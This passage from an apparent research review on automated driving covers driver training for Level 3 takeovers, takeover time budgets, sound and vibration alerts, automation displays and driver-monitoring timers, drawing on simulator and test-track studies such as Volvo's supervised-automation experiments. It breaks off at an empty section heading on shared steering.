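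The later study by DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) did measure behaviour. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, drivers who had learned about their responsibilities took over sooner than those who had learned about the systems' limits, and learning about limits made people, especially novices, less interested in using the systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues also cite Krampell and colleagues (2020) for evidence that awareness of limits can make drivers less willing to rely on automation.

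Those findings seem to conflict with Lee and See's report that people keep using a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand. Both may be right, because a driver who knows about one specific fault knows when to be careful. But a driver may learn only that the system is unreliable from a page that lists rain, snow, sunlight, mud, bike racks, stickers and winding roads, and then adds that the list is incomplete.

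Responsibility is also quicker to teach than the system's limits, and the lesson does not go out of date after a software update. Drivers still need some knowledge of those limits, because a conscientious driver who wrongly believes that the car brakes for stalled vehicles at any speed will wait too long to intervene.

### Practising a takeover

Wang and colleagues combined instruction, practice and feedback in an experiment on Level 3 automated driving with 48 novices, who had held a licence for no more than a year and had never used such systems. Sixteen people learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction, and the driver's legal and practical responsibilities. Another 16 learned the same things and then practised taking over from the system. An instructor first taught them the takeover in steps, starting with putting aside the non-driving task and scanning the road. They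 then carried out four takeovers in the simulator and were told after each one how fast and accurate they had been.

It is less clear what the other 16 drivers received. Wang and colleagues say in one place that this baseline group had no training and in another that it learned the basics of using the system. Either way, these drivers had some experience with takeovers, because all participants had a 30-minute introduction and a practice drive with one takeover request before the training.

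In the test, each participant handled four takeovers while working on a screen, doing either arithmetic that they could pause or a memory task whose pace they could not control. A voice warned them of a construction site or fog bank 6 or 10 seconds in advance.

Both trained groups looked at the road sooner than the baseline group and took over about 0.8 seconds sooner. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 27 metres in that time. The group that had only been taught was just as fast as the group that had also practised.

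Practice seems to have improved the quality of the takeover. Drivers who had practised stayed 11 cm closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group, while those who had only been taught did not differ reliably from either group. The drivers who had practised also looked more at the mirrors and the roadside, and rated the takeovers as less demanding than both other groups did. Trust was similar in all three groups.

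Trained drivers probably responded faster partly because they were already watching the road more before the takeover request. Compared with the baseline group, drivers who had practised spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen, and those who had only been taught spent 15 points less. This is safer, but it gives up some of the freedom to do other things that Level 3 is meant to provide. Wang and colleagues taught drivers that they had "supervisory duties" and told them to supervise the car, which SAE's definition of Level 3 does not require.

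*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) describes a University of Nottingham programme that taught drivers a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards, then assess their position and what they will have to do before taking the controls. Eleven people learned the routine from a narrated 15-minute presentation, while thirteen others spent the same time with a printed manual modelled on one for a car already on sale.

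All participants then spent about ten minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, doing whatever they liked, until the car gave them 60 seconds' notice to prepare to drive. The CHAT group took 7.3 seconds to look at the road and another 1.8 seconds to finish with their phone, book or other task, compared with 21.3 and 11.2 seconds for the manual group. During the handover, the CHAT group checked their mirrors 9.2 times on average, and the manual group once.

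The mirror counts mostly show that participants followed recent instructions, since the presentation taught mirror checks and the manual did not. Better evidence that the training worked is that 10 of the 11 CHAT drivers noticed a car tailgating them during the handover, compared with 3 of the 13 in the manual group. The two groups then controlled the car about equally well. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the naturalistic takeover scenario, the lack of technical takeover skills in the training, and the single session per participant contributed to this result.

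During the automated stretch, CHAT drivers also checked their mirrors about 38 times, or once every 16 seconds, compared with 16 times in the manual group. Drivers would be unlikely to keep up this rate while reading e-mail. The CHAT group felt more time pressure than the manual group. The manual group trusted automation more after a single uneventful drive, while the CHAT group's trust did not change. This fits the idea that trust is self-reinforcing when nothing goes wrong.

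### Why a request makes training easier

Suppose a driver has learned to switch off the cruise control in dark tunnels. To use that lesson, the driver has to notice that the tunnel affects the automation, remember the rule, judge that this tunnel is dark enough, and switch off a system that appears to be working. Nothing prompts any of these steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time (an invented figure), the driver gets it right about 66% of the time. Perfect recall of the rule would raise that only to 73%. An experiment the size of the first one by Zhang and colleagues could easily miss an improvement that small.

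A takeover request signals that the driver needs to act, so training only has to make the response faster and better ordered. The first steps are also the same each time, with the driver dropping the other task, looking up, scanning and taking the controls. Practice should work well for such a routine, for much the same reason that practice with frequent signals can make detection automatic.

A 2012 study by Koustanaï and colleagues had a similar result. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that drivers who read the manual for a forward collision warning and used the system in a simulator understood it better and drove more safely than drivers who only read the manual. A collision warning also calls for a particular response.

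Practice did not make takeovers faster in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which leaves a gap in the argument. Perhaps the single practice takeover that everybody had was enough to teach the basic response, and explaining the driver's responsibilities was enough to make people act on it promptly. To test this, researchers would need a group that practises without being taught about limits or responsibilities.

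This training does little for Level 2, where the dangerous cases are those in which the car gives no warning. Practice could still help if it taught drivers to recognize these cases. The Southampton course came closest to this by showing drivers 20 clips and correcting their answers, but they did no better with potholes than people who had read the manual. Drivers might learn more from seeing simulated failures, such as a car that doesn't slow down for a stalled vehicle, than from more descriptions of when failures can happen.

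### Small groups, short memories and real roads

The groups in these experiments had between 11 and 20 people. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one in spotting the tailgater, but often too few to detect a small one. When researchers compare many outcomes in such small groups, some of the differences they report will be due to chance. The difference in reaction times after practice on the test track may well be one of these.

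The participants also differed from typical car owners. Zhang and colleagues recruited in a college town, and their drivers were unusually well educated. The Nottingham participants were mostly university staff and postgraduates. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose novices and expect that experienced drivers, who already read traffic better, might gain less.

Nobody knows how long the benefits last. The researchers in Pennsylvania, Guangzhou, Southampton and Nottingham all tested people straight after the training, when the lesson was fresh and its purpose obvious, but a driver might first face a serious limit of the automation months after buying the car.

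Shaw and colleagues describe an earlier Nottingham experiment in which people commuted in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. Their control of the car after a takeover generally improved from day to day, with no special training. But they put less and less effort into working out what was happening around them, and stayed with their other tasks for longer each day. Everyday use seems to improve handling but erode the careful checking that CHAT tries to teach, so a single lesson on delivery day may not be enough. Reminders or repeat practice might help, though none of these experiments tested either.

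A simulator also makes the driver's job easier. Participants in the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues knew that a limit might turn up in any two-minute drive, and the instructions told them to look out for it. On a real road, nobody tells the driver when to expect one. If trained people miss a third of the limits when they are expecting them, they will probably miss more on a dull motorway.

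Some evidence from ordinary driving suggests that the effects of attention training can carry over to real roads. Wang and colleagues cite a field study by Pradhan and colleagues (2011) of FOCAL, a programme that teaches novices not to look away from the road for too long. Trained drivers looked away for 2.5 seconds or more in 42% of scenarios, compared with 60% for drivers given a placebo course. But those novices were steering for themselves, and a driver who looks away for too long in an ordinary car soon drifts out of the lane and is startled. Automation keeps the car in its lane, so the driver gets no such reminder.

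## Experiments on takeover requests and displays

A takeover request can replace the reminder that drivers lose under automation. It also gives researchers a definite point from which to time the driver's response, which may be why they have studied requested takeovers far more than unrequested ones. Most of the evidence therefore concerns Level 3 automation, though the findings about sound and vibration should apply to other alerts too.

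### From the signal to a steady car

A driver who receives a request goes through roughly six stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Notice the signal | Time until the eyes leave the other task |
| Look up | Time until the eyes reach the road |
| Understand the scene | Mirror checks, questionnaires afterwards |
| Move hands and feet | Time until the hands touch the wheel or a foot reaches a pedal |
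| Act | Time until the first deliberate steering or braking |
| Steady the car | Hardest braking, sharpest steering, lane position, time to collision |

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Researchers normally report the smallest value during the takeover. Understanding is the hardest stage to measure, because nothing visible marks the moment when a driver understands the situation.

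*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, with no agreed standard. Researchers define even takeover time differently. Some measure it up to the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. But this time hardly varies between easy and difficult situations, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down.

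A short takeover time does not necessarily mean a good takeover. A driver who stamps on the brake after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who spends three seconds checking the mirrors and then changes lane smoothly. A short time may also just reflect how close the danger was. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 experiments, point out that short takeover times typically occur in urgent situations, sometimes with severe braking or steering. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites the possible explanation that drivers accumulate evidence of danger until it passes a threshold, much as they do in manual driving emergencies. If so, a driver would brake early for an obstacle that looms quickly, whether or not they had understood the rest of the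 scene.

Measures of takeover quality can also mislead. Hard braking looks safe because it keeps the time to collision long, but it is unpleasant for the driver and may surprise the car behind. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore combines reaction times with vehicle data and drivers' own ratings. Most researchers have measured less. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. All 36 reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and eight reported crash rates.

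### How much time drivers need

At 120 km/h a car travels 33 metres per second, so a time budget of 5 seconds is about 167 metres and one of 10 seconds is about 333 metres. The average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues was 2.72 seconds, or 91 metres at that speed. With a 5-second budget, this leaves 76 metres to stop, and hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) requires 69 metres. A driver who took 4 seconds to respond would hit a stationary obstacle at about 87 km/h. These calculations assume that the car keeps its speed until the driver acts, but some systems slow down after issuing the request.

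Slow drivers matter more than average ones. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, as a lognormal distribution does. If these times were lognormal, about 29% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds, 8% more than 7 and 1% more than 10. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could probably have responded faster. But the times end at the driver's first input, before the driver has avoided any hazard.

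Researchers have most often used a budget of 7 seconds. Mercedes gave its drivers 10, and approval rules also set a transition period. The recommendations in the review run from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtract the takeover time from each recommended budget and call the remainder the takeover buffer, which averages 6.00 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. Drivers may well need more time than recommended, because in six of the nine experiments in their table that compared several budgets, the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried.

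Drivers react more slowly when a takeover request gives them more time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), they took 2.10 seconds to react with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second one, which still left them 4.1 seconds instead of 2.9. Sun and colleagues cite a smaller increase of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second of warning. Longer budgets generally improve the quality of takeovers even though they slow them down, so choosing the budget with the shortest takeover time would be a mistake.

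Liang and colleagues argue that outcomes eventually get worse again as the time budget grows, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They draw this relationship as an inverted U without numbers, and the decline at long budgets reflects reduced comfort and efficiency more than crashes.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) also ran a simulator experiment with 57 people, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds' notice and a crash blocking the lane ahead, across three traffic densities and three levels of memory-task difficulty. None of the drivers crashed. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and shorter times to collision. Harder memory tasks also shortened the time to collision but did not reliably change braking or steering.

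Every driver had the same 7 seconds to take over, so those who reacted within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. These quick drivers did best on nearly every measure, and Liang and colleagues suggest a 5-to-6-second buffer as a target. The experiment does not show that slower drivers would do equally well with more time, and it could not test whether a buffer longer than 7 seconds is wasted.

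### Sound, light and vibration

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues calculated how much takeover times differed between pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
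| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of light alone | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of light alone | −1.41 s |
| A request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |

The last three rows rest on five or fewer experiments each, but a request that uses only a light is still plainly a bad idea, because a driver looking elsewhere can miss it. When the researchers fitted a model to all 520 averages, the advantage of sound shrank to about half a second, but a car at 120 km/h still travels 17 metres in that time.

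Sound and vibration are much closer in effect. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (2025) pools 60 articles on driving warnings of all kinds, including takeover requests. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.8 counts as large. Compared with no warning, sound shortened response times by 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.61) and vibration by 0.77 (0.22 to 1.32). The article names vibration as the best single signal, but the difference between vibration and sound was only 0.11 (−0.40 to 0.61). The estimate for light was 0.83, but its interval ran from −0.50 to 2.16, so it is unclear from these data whether light helps.

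Drivers responded reliably faster to sound and vibration together than to either alone. Adding light to that pair gained another 0.26, which could be due to chance. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), included in the review by Liang and colleagues, gives an idea of the size of such differences in seconds. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to light, 2.23 to sound, 2.18 to vibration, 1.88 to light and vibration, and 1.95 to all three.

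*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 experiments on takeover requests, found that vibration and other touch signals generally worked better than light, especially when drivers were busy with a visual task. Combining touch with another signal could work better than touch alone. Signals to the hands often worked faster than signals through the seat, though this depended on the situation. At Level 3, however, a driver whose hands are on a phone may not feel a signal from the steering wheel.

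Both meta-analyses measure only response time, so they provide no evidence that a better alert leads to better control. The best hint that it does comes from *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance*, which tested speed and accuracy over nine takeovers. Sound combined with either vibration or air pressure in the steering wheel gave better performance than sound alone. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues report that signals indicating the hazard's location do not make drivers react faster, but such signals might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

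Those researchers doubt that new alerts are worth much more effort, and would rather train drivers and keep handheld devices out of urgent takeovers. The figures support this view, since holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the takeover, more than refining an already audible request is likely to save. BMW puts e-mail and video on the car's central display, which at least keeps the driver's hands free.

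### Warning twice, or to suit the driver

A two-stage warning gives drivers one signal to prepare, for example by putting the phone away and looking around, and a second to take over. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which drivers were sufficiently aware, performed well and were highly satisfied when the signals were 7 seconds apart. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to their other task. This is one of the few designs with evidence of benefits beyond faster takeovers, but the car has to identify the limit of its automation early. At 120 km/h, it travels 233 metres in the 7 seconds between signals alone. Giving that much notice is easy for the end of a mapped motorway section but may be impossible for a stalled car.

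Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested peppermint scent as the first signal in a takeover request. An experimenter operated the scent device by hand, either three seconds before the sound or at the same time. Drivers reported smelling the peppermint in 2 of 8 takeovers with the early scent and 8 of 13 with the simultaneous one. Technical problems reduced the data to 33 takeovers by 18 people, and the two arrangements used different driving scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether peppermint helps. It does show that a scent released on time can reach the driver late or not at all.

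A car could also adjust the time budget to the driver. Liang and colleagues propose adding a fixed buffer to the predicted takeover time: 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error against drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than with a flat 7 seconds, but nobody drove with the rule. The budget also drops oddly just above the 3-second cutoff, from 9.35 seconds for a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds to 8.40 seconds for one of 3.1.

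Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, varied the time budget for taking over between 4, 8 and 12 seconds for 37 people. For another 29, they varied whether the visual request appeared on the windscreen or on a screen beside the wheel. They recommend long budgets and windscreen displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets with the lower screen for hazards in simple surroundings. Giving people less time in a hazard seems mistaken, unless the pressure improves their response by more than the lost seconds worsen it. The recommendations are also inferred from tests of fixed settings, and reaction time was measured up to the press of a button on the wheel, which takes less understanding than steering round an obstacle.

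A more basic problem with adaptive time budgets is that a wrong prediction does the most harm to slow drivers. If the car can detect hazards far enough ahead to give everybody 10 seconds, shortening the budget for people who seem alert saves them little and takes away their margin for error. It makes more sense to adapt the signal, for instance by using a stronger vibration for a driver absorbed in a film.

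### Showing what the car detects and how sure it is

A display can also prepare the driver before a takeover request. The simplest such display counts down to a known limit, such as the end of the motorway. Drivers respond about half a second sooner to requests they can anticipate. They also take more time when they are given more notice. The longest average takeover time in the meta-analysis, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and those drivers still had about 40 seconds left.

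Displays of the automation's confidence are more contentious. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites interviews in which drivers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted to see how uncertain the automation was. Showing low confidence, for example as a percentage or a gauge, reduced their trust in the car and made it less usable. By Lee and See's standard, the display should lower trust when the car is less capable, so only the loss of usability counts against it. The bigger difficulty is that the car has to estimate its own uncertainty correctly, and if it misses a pedestrian completely, it may show high confidence that the road is empty.

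Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that sometimes missed a hazard and issued no takeover request. A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. The rest saw an overlay on the road ahead, with coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for the path it planned over the next 3 to 5 seconds, or both. Each driver met six failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The overlay then showed no box around the pedestrian, or its green line ran straight through the hazard.

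The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points (average 5.2, maximum 7). The green line raised trust by 16 points and the combination raised it by 21 (average 46). Drivers took over in time in 186 of 218 cases, and no display had a statistically significant direct effect on whether they did. Darkness and hidden hazards made far more difference. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a real benefit.

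Wang, He and colleagues argue that the displays help indirectly, because drivers with higher awareness took over more often. However, the drivers rated their awareness after each event, and those who had just caught a failure would probably feel that they had been aware. More worryingly, drivers who had seen the green line trusted the car more than those with no display, even though they gave their ratings just after it had failed. The simulator paused at the driver's first input, so nobody knows whether the displays would have improved the steering or braking that followed.

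Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but a missing box is easy to overlook because the driver must notice the pedestrian before noticing that the box is missing. A planned path that runs through an obstacle seems easier to spot, and Wang, He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the path on the windscreen improved takeovers. The right display probably depends on the type of failure. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 experiments, likewise matches displays to particular takeover events.

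### Showing which mode is on

Drivers need a mode display because Level 2 and Level 3 can feel the same to them. Soares and colleagues point out that the two levels can differ only in who accepts responsibility, with no noticeable difference in the technology.

Takeover experiments reveal little about mode confusion because they measure drivers' responses only from a request or a hazard onward. A driver who wrongly believes that Level 3 is on may be confused for half an hour before either occurs. The meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues includes lights at the edge of the driver's vision that indicate the state of the automation or the surroundings, and these had almost no effect on takeover time. But a mode display is meant to get drivers to watch the road before anything happens, which takeover time does not measure.

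A better test would switch the car from Level 3 to Level 2 during an ordinary drive, then pause the simulation at random moments and ask drivers whether they were allowed to look away. It could compare an icon that names the feature with a message that states the driver's duty, such as "watch the road". In theory, the message should work better because the driver does not have to remember what each feature requires. For now, the case for conspicuous mode displays rests mainly on that reasoning and on aviation accidents such as the one near Strasbourg. Inattention alerts may help some drivers who are confused about the mode, but only after they have looked away.

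### What simulators leave out

As in the training experiments, participants know what to expect. In the Delft simulator used by Liang and colleagues, participants received nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. In 92 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, the same people went through several conditions. Because drivers take over about one second faster the second time, the published averages probably understate how long a driver would take to respond to a first request on a real motorway.

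Simulators could also bias the results in the opposite direction, because a simulated crash is harmless and participants may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Those drivers were presumably trained testers who were watching the road, so the comparison does not show how ordinary owners would behave. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues think simulators may correctly show whether a design makes drivers faster or slower, even where the number of seconds is wrong.

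Takeover performance also depends on how the experiment is set up. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no secondary task. Azimi and colleagues found that drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when the hazard was a pedestrian than when it was a stationary crash. Many experimenters use a blocked lane, which may be one of the easier hazards to handle.

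Most sessions are also too short for drivers to become very bored or sleepy. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave their participants 20 minutes of monotonous driving, which is shorter than many commutes. Serious accidents may come from the rare driver who is asleep, and average takeover times are a poor guide to such cases. These averages also leave out people who never respond, because they have no takeover time to record.

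Automation can also fail without issuing a takeover request. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis came from takeovers after such failures, although these are the dangerous ones for a Level 2 driver. Wang, He and colleagues cite two experiments on these silent failures. In one, when lane keeping failed, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. In the other, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

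## Experiments on driver monitoring, attention reminders and shared steering

Level 2 automation can fail without issuing a takeover request, and improving the request does not help in those cases. Carmakers therefore try to keep the driver ready for the whole journey, mostly with driver monitoring and attention reminders. Some also let the driver share the steering. Reminders are good at getting drivers to look at the road, but some drivers still hit what is in front of them while looking at the road.

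### From sensor to alert

The simplest sensor measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. A light grip may not twist it enough to register, so attentive drivers can get reminders to hold the wheel when they already are. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to make the sensor register their hands without accidentally switching off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. A touch-sensitive wheel avoids this problem because it registers contact without any twisting. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

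A camera can track where the driver is looking. Software locates the driver's face, estimates the direction of the head and eyes, and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the road, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which drivers turn their heads, from "lizard" movements, in which they move mainly their eyes. Lizard movements should be harder to detect, because the head still points forward. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a system must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, with any skin colour, by day and by night. If very dark sunglasses stop it from working, the car must alert the driver within ten seconds.

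The car times how long the driver looks away from the road and issues an alert when the time passes a limit. Euro NCAP wants this alert to combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. If the driver does not look back within three seconds, the car may treat them as unresponsive. It then gives a different warning and has to take over within another five seconds, slowing down in its lane or steering to a safer place to stop. If a driver faints at 120 km/h and the car waits four seconds before its first alert, it could travel 400 metres before taking over, though carmakers may set earlier triggers. Some Level 2 systems also impose a lockout after repeated inattention.

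### Two kinds of timer

Suppose a driver typing a message repeatedly looks at the phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for 1 second. If an alert timer has a 3-second limit and resets with every glance at the road, the driver never gets an alert despite looking away 71% of the time. A timer that adds up the time spent looking at the phone reaches 10 seconds at the end of the fourth look, 13 seconds after the first one began.

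Euro NCAP uses both kinds. It defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds, and the carmaker chooses the exact limit. A short distraction is several looks away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although carmakers may propose other ways of detecting it. These limits are for driving in general, and Euro NCAP grades assisted driving under a separate protocol.

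A timer that adds up glances also needs a rule for when to reset to zero. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares how long the driver must look at the road to reset it. With a 2-second reset, the driver in the example still gets an alert, but a driver who alternates 2.5 seconds on the phone with 2 seconds on the road gets none, despite looking away 56% of the time. Requiring a longer look at the road would alert this driver too, but it would also produce more alerts for people who check their mirrors repeatedly to merge.

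The reset time should depend on how long a driver needs to understand the traffic, which surely varies. Two seconds may be plenty on an empty motorway, but in a busy interchange the driver may notice the car in front in that time and miss the one coming up alongside.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attentive drivers would step in when the automation did nothing. The Volvo Cars researchers ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. For half an hour, each person supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

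In the first experiment, 30 drivers got little information and no reminders. They read that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it anyway. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and the longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the balloon car appeared. This time the car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it braked.

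In the other two experiments the car did not brake. The 16 drivers in the second experiment first read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise and the car's limits. The 60 drivers in the third had half an hour of classroom training, most of them between a day and two weeks beforehand. The training included a video in which the car failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to act. All 76 drivers got reminders when they looked away for too long, and half the drivers in the third experiment also got reminders to hold the wheel.

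| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. Victor and colleagues emphasise that they did so with their eyes on the obstacle, which is true of most of them but not all. Looking away still mattered in the third experiment, where about 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. The other ten, and all five who crashed in the second experiment, kept their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds. Even a perfect gaze monitor would not have alerted these 15 drivers at the end.

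Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, and those who had just hit a garbage bag had a reason to say that they had trusted the car.

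The timing makes the explanation plausible, though. The obstacle came into full view about 60 metres away. With hard braking (8 m/s²), a car needs 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so the driver had just under two seconds to reach the brake. Anyone who waited a second or two to see what the car would do could no longer stop in time and had to steer.

Some drivers may also have looked without seeing. The obstacle was briefly visible from an earlier bend, and six of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had not noticed it then, although their eyes were on the road. Victor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the crashes are better explained by wrong expectations, which a driver-monitoring camera can't do much about either.

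These drivers had received more explicit training than most car buyers get, but half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed it for more than a quarter of them. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, which was a warning of sorts, but six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The bag appeared 15 minutes later, and five drivers hit it.

The 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. The drivers knew they were in a study, with two test leaders in the car, and a few said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so we don't know how many people would have hit the bag without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made that comparison in a simulator. Drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove manually,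 and were closer in time to a collision.

### Do hands on the wheel help?

In the third Volvo experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with hands-on reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without. Seven of those nine had at least one hand on the wheel shortly before the collision. But with groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points, so holding the wheel could still prevent a fair number of crashes.

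Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time when each one looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not respond any sooner. The balloon car surprised drivers earlier than the garbage bag did, but they did not steer any earlier. This suggests much of the delay came between noticing the obstacle and deciding to act, where having a hand on the wheel makes little difference.

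Gaze may be more useful for predicting crashes when measured over a whole journey than in the last few seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Tivesten and others of the half hour before the obstacle appeared. It linked crashing to looking at the road too little, staring at it too fixedly, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common pattern, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A timer that only measures time away from the road would miss drivers who stare too fixedly. A system could also record how quickly drivers respond to reminders and become stricter with slow responders, but whether this would work depends on how many careful drivers also respond slowly.

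A car could also monitor the takeover itself. Sun and colleagues modelled the first seconds of a takeover and tested the model with 41 people in a vehicle linked to a simulation. The model used drivers' steering and pedal use to update its estimate of their state. It predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than versions that did not update, and predicted them earlier. A car could use such predictions to correct a clumsy takeover, but they would not help if the driver never touched the controls.

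### When to remind, and when to lock out

In experiments by Victor and colleagues, a silent message appeared behind the steering wheel when the driver looked away from the road for 3.4 seconds, or looked mostly away over 12 seconds. If the driver ignored this first reminder, or looked away for 7 seconds, the car gave a second reminder and slowed down gently. A person in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders by hand, so the experiments show the effect of reminders when gaze is measured about as well as a human can measure it.

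Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. The median share of glances away that lasted over 2 seconds fell from 11.3% in the first experiment to 7.0% in the second. Some of the improvement may have come from the manual, because the researchers introduced it at the same time as the reminders.

With reminders, drivers also looked away more often, about 664 times an hour instead of 566. They spent 82% of their time looking at the road, compared with 79% without reminders, so the reminders mainly shortened their glances away from it. This is still useful because researchers have tied long glances most closely to crashes, but it also shows that a driver can adapt to a time limit without paying much more attention.

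An earlier reminder would probably shorten glances further, although 3.4 seconds is already stricter than the five that Ford's BlueCruise allows. Victor and colleagues thought a limit below 3.4 seconds would help, but that someone would first have to test whether drivers would accept it. After drivers in the second experiment commented on the reminders, the researchers let drivers in the third look mostly away for 17 seconds instead of 12 before the silent message appeared.

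Lockouts are harder to study on a test track because they are meant to deter inattention, and drivers need time to lose the system, miss it and change their habits. The third Volvo experiment had a top-level alert that inattention had switched the automation off, but losing the automation hardly matters to drivers in a half-hour session with a researcher on board. Month-long field trials are a better way to study lockouts.

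Lockouts could also endanger drowsy drivers. A bored driver may well put down their phone to avoid steering for the next hour, but a driver who keeps looking down because they are falling asleep would lose the system that is holding the car in its lane. Euro NCAP's rules for sleeping drivers take the opposite approach and let carmakers earn points if the car switches on lane centring and adaptive cruise control. A lockout therefore makes sense only if the car can distinguish distraction from drowsiness and delays the lockout until a drowsy driver has stopped somewhere safe.

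### Sharing the steering

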